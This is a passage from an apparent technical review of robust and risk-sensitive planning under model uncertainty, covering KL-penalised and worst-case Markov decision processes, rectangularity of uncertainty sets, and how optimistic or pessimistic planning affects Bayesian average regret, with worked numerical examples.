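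Sharma and colleagues also object to the exponential tilt. They cite simple cases in which an exponential attitude to risk leads to absurd choices, and prefer coherent risk measures, which take the worst expected value over a fixed set of reweightings of the prior. A fixed KL budget gives a coherent risk measure, but a fixed KL penalty doesn't. Their objection is related to the problem that a fixed KL penalty produces more pessimism as the stakes grow, and it is stronger over many steps, because total rewards can become large even when each reward is small.

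Other planners keep the step-by-step structure and change only how they summarise the spread across models. Song and colleagues use a quantile of the posterior in the Bellman equation instead of the exponential tilt. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows any coherent risk measure and reports that a deterministic policy can achieve the best value. *Bayesian Risk-Averse Q-Learning with Streaming Observations* (2023) calls this a nested formulation, because the planner applies the risk measure at every stage rather than once to the total reward.

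The choice of how to summarise a policy's total return is limited because most summaries don't break down into a step-by-step recursion. In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) treat the transition probabilities as random and apply a risk measure to the policy's resulting return. They characterise exactly which risk measures dynamic programming can handle, among those that depend only on the distribution of that return.

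### The first grid-world experiment

Grau-Moya and colleagues illustrate the scheme on a grid where an agent walks from a start tile to a goal. The reward is +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for stepping into a hole, and −0.01 for each step onto an ordinary tile, and γ is 0.9. The agent returns to the start after reaching the goal or falling into a hole. Some tiles are chance tiles, which push the agent onto a neighbouring tile with unknown probabilities. The agent's prior over those probabilities is uniform and stays fixed in this experiment.

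The agent can take a route with chance tiles along the bottom of the grid or one without them along the top. Each side has a broad corridor and a shorter, narrow one where a stray step can be costly. The experiment tries two values of α and two of β:

| α | β | Preferred route | Assumption about chance tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 400 | broad bottom corridor | they will push it the right way |
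| 3 | −400 | broad upper corridor | they will push it the wrong way |
| 11 | −400 | narrow upper corridor | they will push it the wrong way |
| 11 | 400 | narrow bottom corridor, across two chance tiles | they will push it the right way |

In these results, the sign of β determines whether the agent will use the chance tiles, and the size of α determines whether it will take a narrow corridor. At α = 3, it takes a longer route because its own random steps make the corridor dangerous.

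Planners with β = 400 and β = −400 have extreme attitudes. If a chance tile has two exits, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, its mean value under a uniform prior is 0.5, but the first planner values it at 0.985 and the second at 0.015. The experiment therefore comes close to comparing best-case with worst-case planning, and it includes no neutral planner.

Grau-Moya and colleagues then run each policy in two actual environments, one friendly and one unfriendly. In both, each chance tile has an arrow marking one neighbour. The tile sends the agent to that neighbour with probability 0.999 and to a random other neighbour with probability 0.001. The arrows help the agent in the friendly environment and harm it in the unfriendly one. The precise pessimist in the third row avoids the chance tiles, so the choice of environment affects it little, whereas the optimist in the fourth row depends on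 the arrows.

The published results are heat maps of where each agent spent 20,000 steps, alongside maps of where it expected to go. They show the change of route clearly but don't include average reward or regret, so readers can't tell from them how much the optimist gains in the friendly environment, or whether that would make up for its losses in the unfriendly one. A second experiment in the same paper lets the agent learn about the tiles and does record rewards.

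### Later work on free-energy planning

More recent papers extend robust free-energy planning from small grids to robots, but they represent uncertainty differently. *Distributionally Robust Free Energy Principle for Decision-Making* (Shafiei, Jesawada and colleagues, 2025) presents DR-FREE, a method that starts with one trained transition model and a radius for each state and action. The planner prepares for the worst next-state distribution whose KL divergence from the trained model is within that radius. The policy has the same exponential form as in the 2016 scheme, so actions with a higher worst-case cost are less likely. DR-FREE has no optimistic version.

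The term "free energy" also has more than one meaning. In DR-FREE, it is the expected cost plus the divergence of the agent's behaviour from a reference model, which may encode a destination rather than a belief about the world. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* distinguishes this use, which is common in theories of the brain, from the trade-off between reward and divergence that underlies the tilted value.

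DR-FREE perturbs the next-state probabilities directly instead of tilting the weights on a set of models. When the KL divergence is limited to a small radius, the worst case is an exponential tilt over next states, as in risk-sensitive control. If the trained model is a fair coin, heads is the better outcome and the radius is 0.05, the planner uses a 34 per cent chance of heads, even if the coin is known to be fair. Only the radius can therefore separate chance from ignorance, so the designer should set it close to zero wherever the probabilities are well established.

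Shafiei and colleagues tested the method on small wheeled robots that had to cross an arena with obstacles, using a transition model trained on deliberately biased position data. Robots that used the robust method reached the goal in every run, while those that planned as if the model were correct crashed unless the shortest path happened to be clear. When the experimenters supplied a correct model, a radius of zero was enough. But when they increased the original radius by half, the method gave so much weight to model uncertainty that the robot headed for the region where the model was least uncertain and hit a known obstacle on the way.

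In a simulated task with a four-legged walker, Shafiei and colleagues ran each method 30 times. The walker reached a failure state in 6 per cent of episodes without robustness and in none with it. This difference of about two runs is weak evidence by itself, although DR-FREE also had the highest average return. In both tests DR-FREE chose its actions one step at a time, so the results support choosing the next action cautiously but don't show whether caution works well when it accumulates over a long plan.

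*Learning-Based Robust Control* (Jesawada, Russo and colleagues, 2026) adds learning, with the agent estimating the transition model and the costs from its own experience. Its reference model is a more spread-out version of the estimated transitions, which encourages it to explore, while the worst-case step keeps it cautious about errors in the estimates. The same KL budget can also cover errors in the costs. If the agent treats accumulated cost as part of the state, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, an error of up to Δ in a single cost takes up at most Δ²/(2σ²) of the budget, which is the KL divergence between two normal distributions with standard deviation σ whose means differ by Δ. Jesawada and colleagues report that a robot arm trained in simulation completed a tabletop task on the real hardware without further training.

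Shafiei, Rodrigues and Russo (2026), in *Free-Energy Minimizing Policies Under Generative Model Ambiguity*, move the uncertainty to the reference model and treat the environment as known. Their planner is therefore pessimistic about the target it should steer towards rather than about the effects of its actions. Finding the worst reference is no longer a convex problem, and their proof sketch shows only that the algorithm reaches a point where no small change would make things worse, which might not be the true worst case. In simulation the policy balanced a pendulum, but the test did not compare it with a non-robust policy.

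## Best-case and worst-case planning over a set of models

Like DR-FREE, most robust planners do not assign weights to alternative models. They define an uncertainty set around a central estimate of the transition probabilities. A pessimistic planner then picks the policy with the highest value under the worst model in the set, while an optimistic one uses the best model instead.

The pessimistic version is called a robust Markov decision process. Satia and Lave studied it in 1973, but most current work builds on Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. Robert Givan, Sonia Leach and Thomas Dean included both the optimistic and pessimistic versions in their bounded-parameter Markov decision process of 2000. Each transition probability lies in an interval, so each policy has a range of values at every state, from its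 value under the worst model to its value under the best.

### The inner step

Suppose an action can lead to one of three states, worth 10, 5 and 0, with estimated probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Its expected value is 6.5. Let the uncertainty set contain every distribution whose probabilities differ from these by at most 0.2 in total, counting both increases and decreases. The increases must equal the decreases, so at most 0.1 of probability can move between states. In the best model, 0.1 moves from the state worth 0 to the state worth 10, so the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the expected value is 7.5. The worst model has the opposite shift, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and an expected value of 5.5.

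The optimistic and pessimistic changes need not be symmetric. If the total change can be 0.6, each planner can move 0.3 of probability. The optimist takes 0.2 from the worst state, which empties it, and 0.1 from the middle one, for a value of 9. The pessimist can take all 0.3 from the best state, for a value of 3.5. In general, the planner sorts the next states by value and moves probability from one end to the other until the allowance runs out. *Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2018) gives an exact algorithm that runs in time nearly proportional to the number of next states.

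Intervals need a slightly different procedure, which Buffet and Aberdeen (2004), in *Planning with Robust (L)RTDP*, take from Givan and colleagues. The planner gives every next state its lowest allowed probability, then assigns the remaining probability from the worst state upwards, raising each state to its upper limit before moving to the next. With intervals of ±0.1 around the estimates above, the answer is again 5.5, because with three next states the two sets are identical. With more states, intervals allow a wider range of distributions. If four states worth 10, 8, 2 and 0 each have probability ¼, the mean is 5. Limiting the total change to 0.2 gives a worst-case mean of 4, while intervals of ±0.1 give 3.4, because both good states can lose 0.1 at once. Nilim and El Ghaoui similarly object that intervals can describe statistical uncertainty badly and make the policy too cautious.

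Nilim and El Ghaoui prefer to keep the models under which the observed transitions are likely enough, which is equivalent to limiting KL divergence. Finding the worst model then means searching over a single number, and they calculate that robustness multiplies the computation needed for planning only by a logarithmic factor. A KL limit also changes the shape of the worst case. In the three-state example, a radius of 0.0325 around the estimate gives a worst distribution of about 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29 and a value of 5.49, with the best state losing probability and both of the others gaining some.

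The choice of distance matters most for transitions with an estimated probability of zero. If the action had a fourth next state worth −100, with an estimated probability of zero, a total change of 0.2 would let 0.1 of probability go there, and the action's worst value would fall from 5.5 to −4.5. A limit on the divergence of the new distribution from the estimate would keep that state's probability at zero. Nilim and El Ghaoui's likelihood sets use the opposite direction, the divergence of the observed frequencies from the candidate model, so states that have not been observed can have positive probability. This is sensible when zero means "never observed", but it makes the set of models needlessly large when the planner knows the transition is impossible.

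### From one step to a plan

The planner puts the inner step inside the Bellman equation. If P(s, a) is the set of next-state distributions allowed for state s and action a, the pessimist solves

$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{T \in P(s,a)} \sum_{s'} T(s')\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

and the optimist replaces the minimum with a maximum. As Buffet and Aberdeen observe, the optimist's problem is an ordinary decision process in which each decision picks a model as well as an action. Repeated sweeps converge in both cases, just as they do with a tilted belief.

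The hiker's mean estimate of θ is 2/3. If we allow a total change of 0.2, θ lies between 0.57 and 0.77. At the low end, repeated fording is worth 5.74, so a pessimist walks to the bridge. At the high end, it is worth 8.23, so an optimist fords.

Buffet and Aberdeen work out what such protection costs in a tiny problem with two ways of reaching a goal. Both send the planner back to the start when they fail. One costs 1 per attempt and succeeds with a known probability of 0.3. The other costs about 0.87 per attempt and also has an estimated success probability of 0.3, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. The expected total costs are:

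| Plan | Worst model | Estimated model | Best model | Average over the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (cheaper attempts) | 8.90 | 2.90 | 1.70 | 3.52 |
| Robust (known odds) | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

The last column averages cost over the interval, treating every probability as equally likely. The robust plan has the lower average cost, although the ordinary plan has the lower cost under the estimated model. Total cost climbs steeply as the success probability falls, so the bad models raise the average by more than the good ones lower it. A planner that minimised average cost over the same models would therefore choose the robust plan without any pessimism, and here planning for the worst case happens to correct the mean-model planner's error. If the interval were narrower than about 0.35, the ordinary plan would have the lower average cost, and the robust planner would be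 accepting a higher average in return for its guarantee.

Redrawing the model at every step makes a tilted planner less pessimistic about repeated actions, but not a worst-case planner, because Nature can choose the same bad θ every time. Nilim and El Ghaoui prove that in an infinite-horizon discounted problem, Nature does equally well whether it must fix one model at the start or may change models at every step. In this setting, the worst-case planner can also follow a fixed rule from states to actions, with no memory of earlier steps, so it never takes an action in order to learn.

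That conclusion depends on which intermediate models the set contains. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example equivalent to choosing repeatedly between two doors, one of which always leads to a reward of 1. If the set contains only the two models "left door" and "right door", the planner can try one door at random and choose correctly from then on. With γ = 0.9, this guarantees 4.29, against 2.37 for the best policy without memory. If the set also contains every model in between, Nature can make each door lead to the reward half the time. The planner then has nothing to learn, and no policy can guarantee more than 2.37.

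### Rectangularity

The robust Bellman equation is only correct for rectangular sets, where Nature's choice of probabilities at one state does not restrict its choice at any other. Grand-Clément describes a simple test that combines any two models in the set into a third, which follows the first at some states and the second at the rest. A rectangular set always contains this third model.

Nilim and El Ghaoui, and Iyengar, let Nature choose the transition probabilities separately for every pair of state and action, an assumption called (s, a)-rectangularity. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2013), Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem require independence only between states, called s-rectangularity, so the probabilities for different actions at the same state can be linked. The review *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) explains that Nature sees the action before choosing the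 probabilities under (s, a)-rectangularity, but has to choose them before seeing the action under s-rectangularity.

Buffet and Aberdeen illustrate this with a penalty shot. A striker shoots left or right, and the goalkeeper dives left with some unknown probability. If Nature can choose that probability separately for left and right shots, the keeper always dives toward the ball and the striker never scores. If the same probability must apply to both, a striker who picks a side at random scores half the time. The best policy under s-rectangularity may therefore be random, whereas under (s, a)-rectangularity the planner can do just as well by always taking the same action in a given state.

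Dynamic programming needs rectangularity because it summarises everything that can happen after a state in one number. The equation finds a separate minimum at each state, and these minima are consistent only if a single model in the set produces all of them. Suppose the hiker has to take a boat and then wade across a ford, and receives a reward of 1 if both succeed. High water helps the boat and hurts the ford, so the boat succeeds with probability r and the ford with probability 1 − r, where r lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Step-by-step minimisation assumes low water for the boat and high water for the ford, and values the trip at 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. The worst single value of r gives 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. The lower figure is still a valid guarantee, but a hiker who relied on it would turn down the trip for a sure reward of 0.15. An optimist who maximises step by step expects 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49,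 although no single value of r gives more than 0.25.

The type of rectangularity matters more if the planner wants the highest average reward per step, without discounting. Ambuj Tewari and Peter Bartlett extended bounded-parameter processes to this criterion in 2007. In *Beyond discounted returns*, Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (2023) show that some fixed, non-random policy is optimal if the sets are (s, a)-rectangular and closed. With s-rectangular sets, there may be no optimal policy, only policies whose average reward comes ever closer to a limit. Nobody has found an efficient algorithm that works in general, even for (s, a)-rectangular sets.

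### Why linked models are hard

Without rectangularity, even calculating how badly a given policy might do can be hard. Wiesemann and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and others to show why the worst case is hard to compute when transition probabilities are linked across states. A traveller moves between n towns along one-way roads. She makes no decisions, starts at home and receives 1 whenever she is there. Nature sets the probability of each road to keep her away from home, but the probabilities of the roads into each town must add up to 1, as must those of the roads out. Under this linking rule, her average time between visits home can't exceed n steps, so her value is at least 1/(1 − γⁿ). Nature can reach that bound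 only if the roads allow a tour that visits every town once before returning home. Computing the worst case would therefore reveal whether such a tour exists, which is a famously hard problem. Without the linking rule, the worst case would be easy to compute, because Nature could send her into a loop that never returned home whenever the roads allowed one.

Linked models also complicate policies, because the best policy can depend on where the planner expects to start. Grand-Clément gives an example in which one unknown number governs two states, and the worst case is a high value at one state and a low value at the other. A planner certain to start at the second state should always take the first action there, but one equally likely to start at either state should randomise at the second, because no single value is the worst for both.

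### Small deviations that compound

A plan with ten steps, each with a failure probability of 0.05, succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60. If the failure probability of each step can range from 0.01 to 0.10, a rectangular set lets all ten take the same extreme value, and the chance of success is 0.90 at best and 0.35 at worst. Over fifty steps, the central estimate is 0.08 and the same ranges give 0.61 at best and 0.005 at worst, so modest uncertainty about each step makes the success of a long plan very uncertain.

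Whether this is excessive depends on why the steps are uncertain. Suppose the planner estimated the ten probabilities from separate data, and each has a 5 per cent chance of being as high as 0.10. The chance that all ten are that high is about one in ten trillion, so planning for a success rate of 0.35 is far too cautious. But if one cause affects every step, such as a swollen river or a faulty batch of equipment, the high probabilities occur together and 0.35 may be realistic. A rectangular set does not distinguish between these two situations. Optimistic planning has the opposite problem, since it assumes that all ten probabilities take their most favourable values at once.

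### Coupled sets

One remedy is to limit how many deviations can occur together. Grand-Clément covers sets called "lightning does not strike twice", which cap the number of states at which the true model departs from the estimate. If at most two of the ten steps can have a failure probability of 0.10, the worst chance of success is 0.95⁸ × 0.90², or 0.54, and the best is 0.65. In a plan that never revisits a state, the worst case is easy to compute by treating the number of deviations left as part of the state, so a cap of two triples the number of states. The k-rectangular sets of Shie Mannor and colleagues generalise this. Nature's earlier choices can affect its later options, but at any point there are at most k possible sets of options, few enough for the planner to track.

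Another approach builds all the transition probabilities from a few uncertain factors, such as the weather or a patient's underlying health. Vineet Goyal and Grand-Clément called such sets r-rectangular and proposed them as less conservative than independent sets. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) prove in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that only (s, a)- and s-rectangular sets allow dynamic programming for all rewards. r-rectangular sets also allow it if rewards don't depend on the next state, but every policy then has the same worst case as under the smallest rectangular set that contains all the factor models. The factors may still help a planner find a tighter rectangular set than one drawn by hand, but they don't link the worst cases at different steps.

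*Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Liu and Xu, 2025) assumes that the planner knows several component distributions for each state and action but not their weights in the mixture. This excludes transitions that no mixture could produce. In the paper's example with three next states, the mixture set is a line segment, while the smallest conventional set around the estimate that covers this segment is a two-dimensional area. The approach has a similar limitation, because the weights can still vary independently across states and actions. The range of possible transitions at each step may shrink, but a ten-step plan can still face the worst allowed transition at every step.

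### A hard set or a penalty for leaving the estimate

*Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats both the hard set and its main alternative, a penalty. These correspond to the budget and the charge for a single decision, but apply to next-state distributions instead of beliefs about models. In the hard-set version, Nature must stay within a radius ρ of the estimate at every state and action. In the penalty version, Nature incurs a penalty of λ times the divergence, where λ plays the role of 1/|β|.

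For KL divergence, the two inner problems are closely related. If T₀ is the estimated distribution and V the value of the next state, the lowest expected value in the hard set is

$$\min_{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,T_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_p[V] \;=\; \max_{\nu\ge 0}\Big\{-\nu\log\mathbb{E}_{T_0}\big[e^{-V/\nu}\big]-\nu\rho\Big\}$$

The first term in the braces is the value the penalty version gives when λ = ν. A hard set therefore behaves like a penalty whose coefficient ν the planner must compute separately for each state and action, with νρ then subtracted.

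In the three-state example, a radius of 0.0325 gives ν of about 15.9. A penalty planner with λ = 15.9 plans for the same distribution but values the action at 6.00 instead of 5.49, because it adds the penalty back. With λ fixed, the penalty planner becomes less cautious as the stakes shrink, so the two planners can choose differently near the end of a task, when little reward remains. If the next states are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, the hard-set planner still values the action 16 per cent below its expected value, but the penalty planner's reduction falls from 8 per cent to less than 1 per cent. Given a sure alternative worth 0.6, the hard-set planner would take it, while the penalty planner would take the uncertain action, which it values at 0.645.

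Hansen and colleagues could match any budget with a penalty for a single decision because there was one budget and one multiplier. With a separate radius at every state and action, each pair has its own multiplier. The two planners still reach identical values and policies if the penalty planner uses ν(s, a) as its coefficient at each pair and subtracts ν(s, a)ρ from the reward, but finding those coefficients requires solving the hard-set problem first. One common λ gives the same policy if the multiplier equals λ at every pair, the radius is the same everywhere and the task never ends, because the two sets of values then differ only by a constant. This requires the values of the next states to be spread out similarly after every action, which is rare. More often the policies agree because one action's value exceeds the others' by more than either kind of pessimism takes away.

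The penalty does have an advantage when deviations compound. It applies at every step, so ten equal deviations use ten times as much divergence as one, and a fixed λ corresponds to a single KL budget shared across the whole plan. Suppose Nature has a total budget of 0.021 in the ten-step example, enough to raise one step's failure probability from 0.05 to 0.10. At worst, Nature can lower the plan's chance of success from 0.60 to about 0.50 by making each step slightly riskier. A rectangular set with that radius at every step lowers it to 0.35. The shared budget links the steps, but the penalty form keeps dynamic programming simple because the divergence of a whole path is the expected sum of the divergences at its steps. This is a strong reason to prefer the penalty when a planner's estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction everywhere.

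Penalties can also help when a set is not rectangular. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) points out that a large enough KL penalty leaves each policy with only one worst model, even in a convex set whose states are linked. The worst model then no longer jumps when the policy changes slightly, which makes it more reliable to improve the policy gradually. But a large penalty also keeps the worst model close to the estimated one, so the planner loses some protection against errors in the estimate.

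## Average regret: what deviating costs when the prior is right

A planner that leans towards bad or good models may turn down the action its prior favours, and regret measures what this costs. Let V^π(θ) be the value of policy π if θ is the true model, and V*(θ) the best value that any policy could achieve in that model. The regret of π in model θ is

$$R(\pi,\theta) = V^*(\theta) - V^\pi(\theta)$$

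Regret is zero if the policy does as well as it could have done with full knowledge of θ, and positive otherwise. If a ford's true success rate is 1/2, taking the bridge is worth 6 to the hiker and always fording is worth 4.55, so always fording has a regret of 1.45. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, show that regret in one model is the expected sum of the losses at each step. Trying this ford once, then taking the bridge if that fails, is worth 5.2, which is 0.8 less than taking the bridge at once. A hiker who always fords makes 1.82 attempts on average, with later attempts discounted, so the expected total loss is 1.82 × 0.8, which is again about 1.45.

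A planner that doesn't know θ has a separate regret for each model. Average regret weights these by the prior:

$$\bar R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[V^*(\theta) - V^\pi(\theta)\big]$$

Maximum regret is the largest regret over an uncertainty set, and it uses no weights. Savage's rule minimises it. In the earlier example, a safe action gives a reward of 0.5, and an unknown action gives a reward of 1 with a probability of either 0.2 or 0.9, each equally likely. If the probability is 0.2, the safe action is best and the unknown one has a regret of 0.3. If it is 0.9, the unknown action is best and the safe one has a regret of 0.4.

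| Choice | Regret if θ = 0.2 | Regret if θ = 0.9 | Average regret | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Unknown with probability 4/7, otherwise safe | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The unknown action has lower average and maximum regret than the safe one here, but the two measures can disagree. If the prior weight on θ = 0.9 were 0.4 instead of 0.5, average regret would be 0.16 for the safe action and 0.18 for the unknown one, while the maximum regrets would stay the same. Minimising maximum regret also differs from planning for the worst model. An infinitely pessimistic planner takes the safe action, despite its larger maximum regret, because 0.5 is more than the unknown action's worst case of 0.2.

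### Averaging over models and averaging over time

In work on learning, "average regret" often means the total regret of a run divided by the number of steps. Suppose the planner in the example chooses ten times and learns θ after the first choice. If it starts with the unknown action, its regret averaged over the two models is 0.15 in the first round and zero after that. The total is 0.15, but the average per step is 0.015. A longer run would lower the per-step average without making the first choice any better.

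*Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023) separates the two kinds of average. It defines Bayesian regret for one policy in one episode, as an average over the prior, and then adds this up over many episodes as the policy changes. *Chained Information-Theoretic bounds and Tight Regret Rate for Linear Bandit Problems* (2024) defines regret directly as a total over time, comparing the agent with one that knows the true reward function. *Information-directed sampling for bandits* (Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani, 2025) gives later rewards less weight, as in the hiker example. It calculates the best discounted total in each possible world, averages these totals using the agent's belief, and subtracts the value of the agent's policy.

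This last approach suits measuring how much value a planner loses by deviating from a prior. The planner's value in each model already covers the whole run, and the prior weights the average over models.

### Average regret and average value

The best achievable value V*(θ) depends on the model but not on the planner's policy. Since the average of a difference is the difference of the averages,

$$\bar R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[V^*(\theta)\big] - \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[V^\pi(\theta)\big]$$

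The first term is the same for every policy, so a policy has the lowest average regret exactly when it has the highest prior-average value. In the example, the first term is (0.5 + 0.9)/2, or 0.70. The safe action has an average value of 0.50 and the unknown action 0.55, so their average regrets are 0.20 and 0.15, as shown in the table.

Su and Petrik (2024) state this result for multi-step plans in *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*. They consider only policies that ignore the history of the run, but the argument works for any set of policies as long as the benchmark stays fixed. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) likewise concludes that, for a policymaker with quadratic losses, the rule with the lowest expected loss also has the lowest expected regret.

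*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) draws a common textbook contrast between an agent that maximises expected utility and one that minimises regret. The regret minimiser there has no prior and minimises its maximum regret, so the identity does not apply to it. If it averaged regret over the same prior, it would choose the same policy as the utility maximiser.

The proof relies on averages being linear, so it doesn't carry over to other summaries of regret. Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, prove the identity for single decisions with linear rewards, but spend most of the paper on a high quantile of regret, which they also call Bayesian regret. In their simulations, they computed the 90th percentile of regret from the planner's own posterior, so the prior was right by construction. Choosing the action with the highest posterior mean,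 which minimises average regret, did worse on this measure than a method that randomised among actions to hedge. It still did better than a pessimistic method that subtracts a multiple of each action's standard deviation from its mean, and they found no multiple for which the pessimistic method did better.

### The price of deviating

If the prior is right, meaning that models occur with the frequencies it assigns, then no optimistic or pessimistic planner can have lower average regret than the Bayes planner, which already maximises prior-average value. A pessimistic planner can still do better in a particular case. For example, if θ is 0.2, the safe action gains 0.3 over the Bayes planner's choice.

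*Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) splits any policy's average regret into the Bayes planner's average regret and the policy's shortfall from the Bayes planner. For the safe action, the average regret of 0.20 is the sum of 0.15 and 0.05. The 0.15 comes from not knowing θ, and decision analysts call it the expected value of perfect information. The 0.05 comes from deviating from the Bayes planner.

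The hiker loses more by deviating from the Bayes plan. If she knew θ before she set out, her best choices would be worth 7.44 on average over the posterior she formed from watching four strangers. The Bayes plan, which tries the ford once, is worth 6.8, so its average regret is 0.64. A pessimist who refuses to try the ford and takes the bridge at once gets 6, so her average regret is 1.44, more than twice that of the Bayes plan.

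The identity gives only the size of the average loss, and whether that loss is worth accepting depends on what else the planner cares about. In the example with the safe and unknown actions, the pessimist gives up 0.05 on average and raises its expected payoff in the worse model from 0.2 to 0.5. Someone who couldn't get by on 0.2 might reasonably accept that, much as people buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average.

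The Bayes planner's own regret depends on the prior, and is zero when the prior puts all its weight on one model. In the example it peaks at 0.171, when the weight on θ = 0.9 is 3/7 and the two actions are equally good on average. No planner can achieve a lower maximum regret than this, and the randomised choice in the table achieves it. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the Bayes planner's highest regret over all priors always equals the lowest achievable maximum regret when the set of models is finite. Minimising maximum regret thus amounts to planning for the prior under which the Bayes planner's regret is highest.

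*When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) describes a compromise for researchers who have a prior but don't fully trust it. The rule balances average regret against maximum regret and must keep at least a chosen fraction of the Bayes rule's improvement in average regret. In the example, a planner that takes the unknown action with probability 0.8 has an average regret of 0.16 and a maximum regret of 0.24. Both figures are between those of the even hedge and those of the unknown action.

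### Thresholds in the deviation parameter

The deviation parameter β affects average regret only by changing the planner's action. When there are few actions, a small deviation usually doesn't change which one the planner chooses, so average regret stays the same. In the example, average regret is 0.15 for every β above about −0.83. Below that threshold, the planner switches to the safe action and average regret rises to 0.20. Further pessimism doesn't raise it because there is no other action to switch to.

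If the safe action yields 0.6, the best achievable value is 0.75 on average, so average regret is 0.15 for the safe action and 0.20 for the unknown one. An optimist past the corresponding threshold of about +0.83 chooses the unknown action and therefore has 0.05 more average regret.

The average regret from a single decision is at most the amount by which the tilt changes the value of one action. Suppose the Bayes planner would take action *a*, but a pessimist takes action *b*. The pessimist chose *b*, so its tilted value for *b* is at least its tilted value for *a*. A pessimistic tilted value is never above the prior mean, so the prior mean of *b* is also at least the tilted value of *a*. The regret is therefore at most the amount by which the tilt lowers the value of *a*. At β = −1, the tilt lowers the value of the unknown action from 0.55 to 0.49, so the bound is 0.06, and the actual regret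 is 0.05. For an optimist, the regret is at most the amount by which the tilt raises the value of the action it chooses.

Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result in probability, bounds both amounts. Let r be the widest range of values that any one action has across the models. A tilt then changes an action's value by at most |β|r²/8. If the average value of the Bayes planner's choice is at least g higher than that of every alternative, a tilt weaker than 8g/r² can't change the decision. In the example, this gives 8 × 0.05/0.7², or about 0.82, just below the actual threshold of 0.83.

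A pessimist that subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation can lose more, because when uncertainty is small, the standard deviation is much larger than the variance. Petrik and colleagues construct a case in which one action has a certain return of 0 and several others have uncertain returns. They set the mean of each uncertain action equal to its penalty, so the pessimist scores every action at 0, and they break the tie in favour of the certain action. With a penalty of two standard deviations, the pessimist's average regret exceeds the Bayes planner's by two standard deviations.

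If the planner can divide one unit of money between the safe and unknown actions, a pessimist's average regret grows gradually as β falls. A neutral planner puts all the money on the unknown action, and so does a pessimist with β above about −0.41. Below that point, the pessimist puts a share of 0.41/|β| on the unknown action. Its average regret is 0.18 at β = −1 and 0.19 at β = −3, and it approaches 0.20 as the share shrinks. An optimist never divides its money, because its tilted value is highest when all the money is on one action.

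When losses are quadratic, a small deviation from the best policy adds very little expected loss. If a central bank sets its interest rate slightly above or below the best one, the added loss grows with the square of the error, so a tilt that moves the rate twice as far adds four times the loss. In the problem that *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* analyses, the best rule doesn't depend on the variances of the economic shocks, so more volatile shocks are not by themselves a reason to set a different rate.

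### The mean-model planner is not the Bayes planner

The guarantee about average regret applies to the Bayes planner, but as β approaches zero, the step-by-step scheme of Grau-Moya and colleagues plans with the mean model. Tilting that scheme toward optimism or pessimism can therefore lower average regret even when the prior is right.

Suppose someone owns a machine that earns 1 a day. After each day it keeps running with a fixed probability p. The owner thinks p is equally likely to be 0, so that the machine breaks after its first day, or 1, so that it never breaks. The discount factor is 0.9. The owner can sell the machine for 3, but only before the first day.

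If V(p) is the value of keeping the machine, then V(p) = 1 + 0.9pV(p), which gives V(p) = 1/(1 − 0.9p).

| Choice | Value if p = 0 | Value if p = 1 | Average value | Value in the mean model | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 1 | 10 | 5.5 | 1.82 | 1.0 |
| Sell for 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 |

The mean model sets p to 1/2, so a mean-model planner values the machine at 1.82 and sells it. With full knowledge, the owner would get 3 or 10, an average of 6.5. The average regret is therefore 3.5 for selling and 1.0 for keeping the machine. The owner's prior is correct, so the whole difference of 2.5 comes from replacing two possible machines with one average machine.

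The mean model goes wrong because the machine's value is a convex function of p. Raising p from 0 to 1/2 adds only 0.82 to the value, while raising it from 1/2 to 1 adds another 8.18. A higher p increases both the machine's chance of surviving each day and its chance of reaching later days. Under the prior, the machine has a 1/2 chance of surviving ten days, but in the mean model it has to pass ten independent coin tosses, so the chance is 1 in 1,024.

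Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, give two conditions under which the mean model gets a policy's average value right. The unknown transition probabilities at different states must be independent, and a run must never visit the same state twice. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) proves the main step, that under these conditions the chance of reaching a next state is uncorrelated with that state's value. The machine breaks the second condition because it returns to the same running state every day. The machine's chance of continuing and the value of continuing are both high if p is 1 and both low if p is 0. The average of p × V(p) is 5, but the mean-model calculation in effect multiplies two separate averages, which ignores the correlation.

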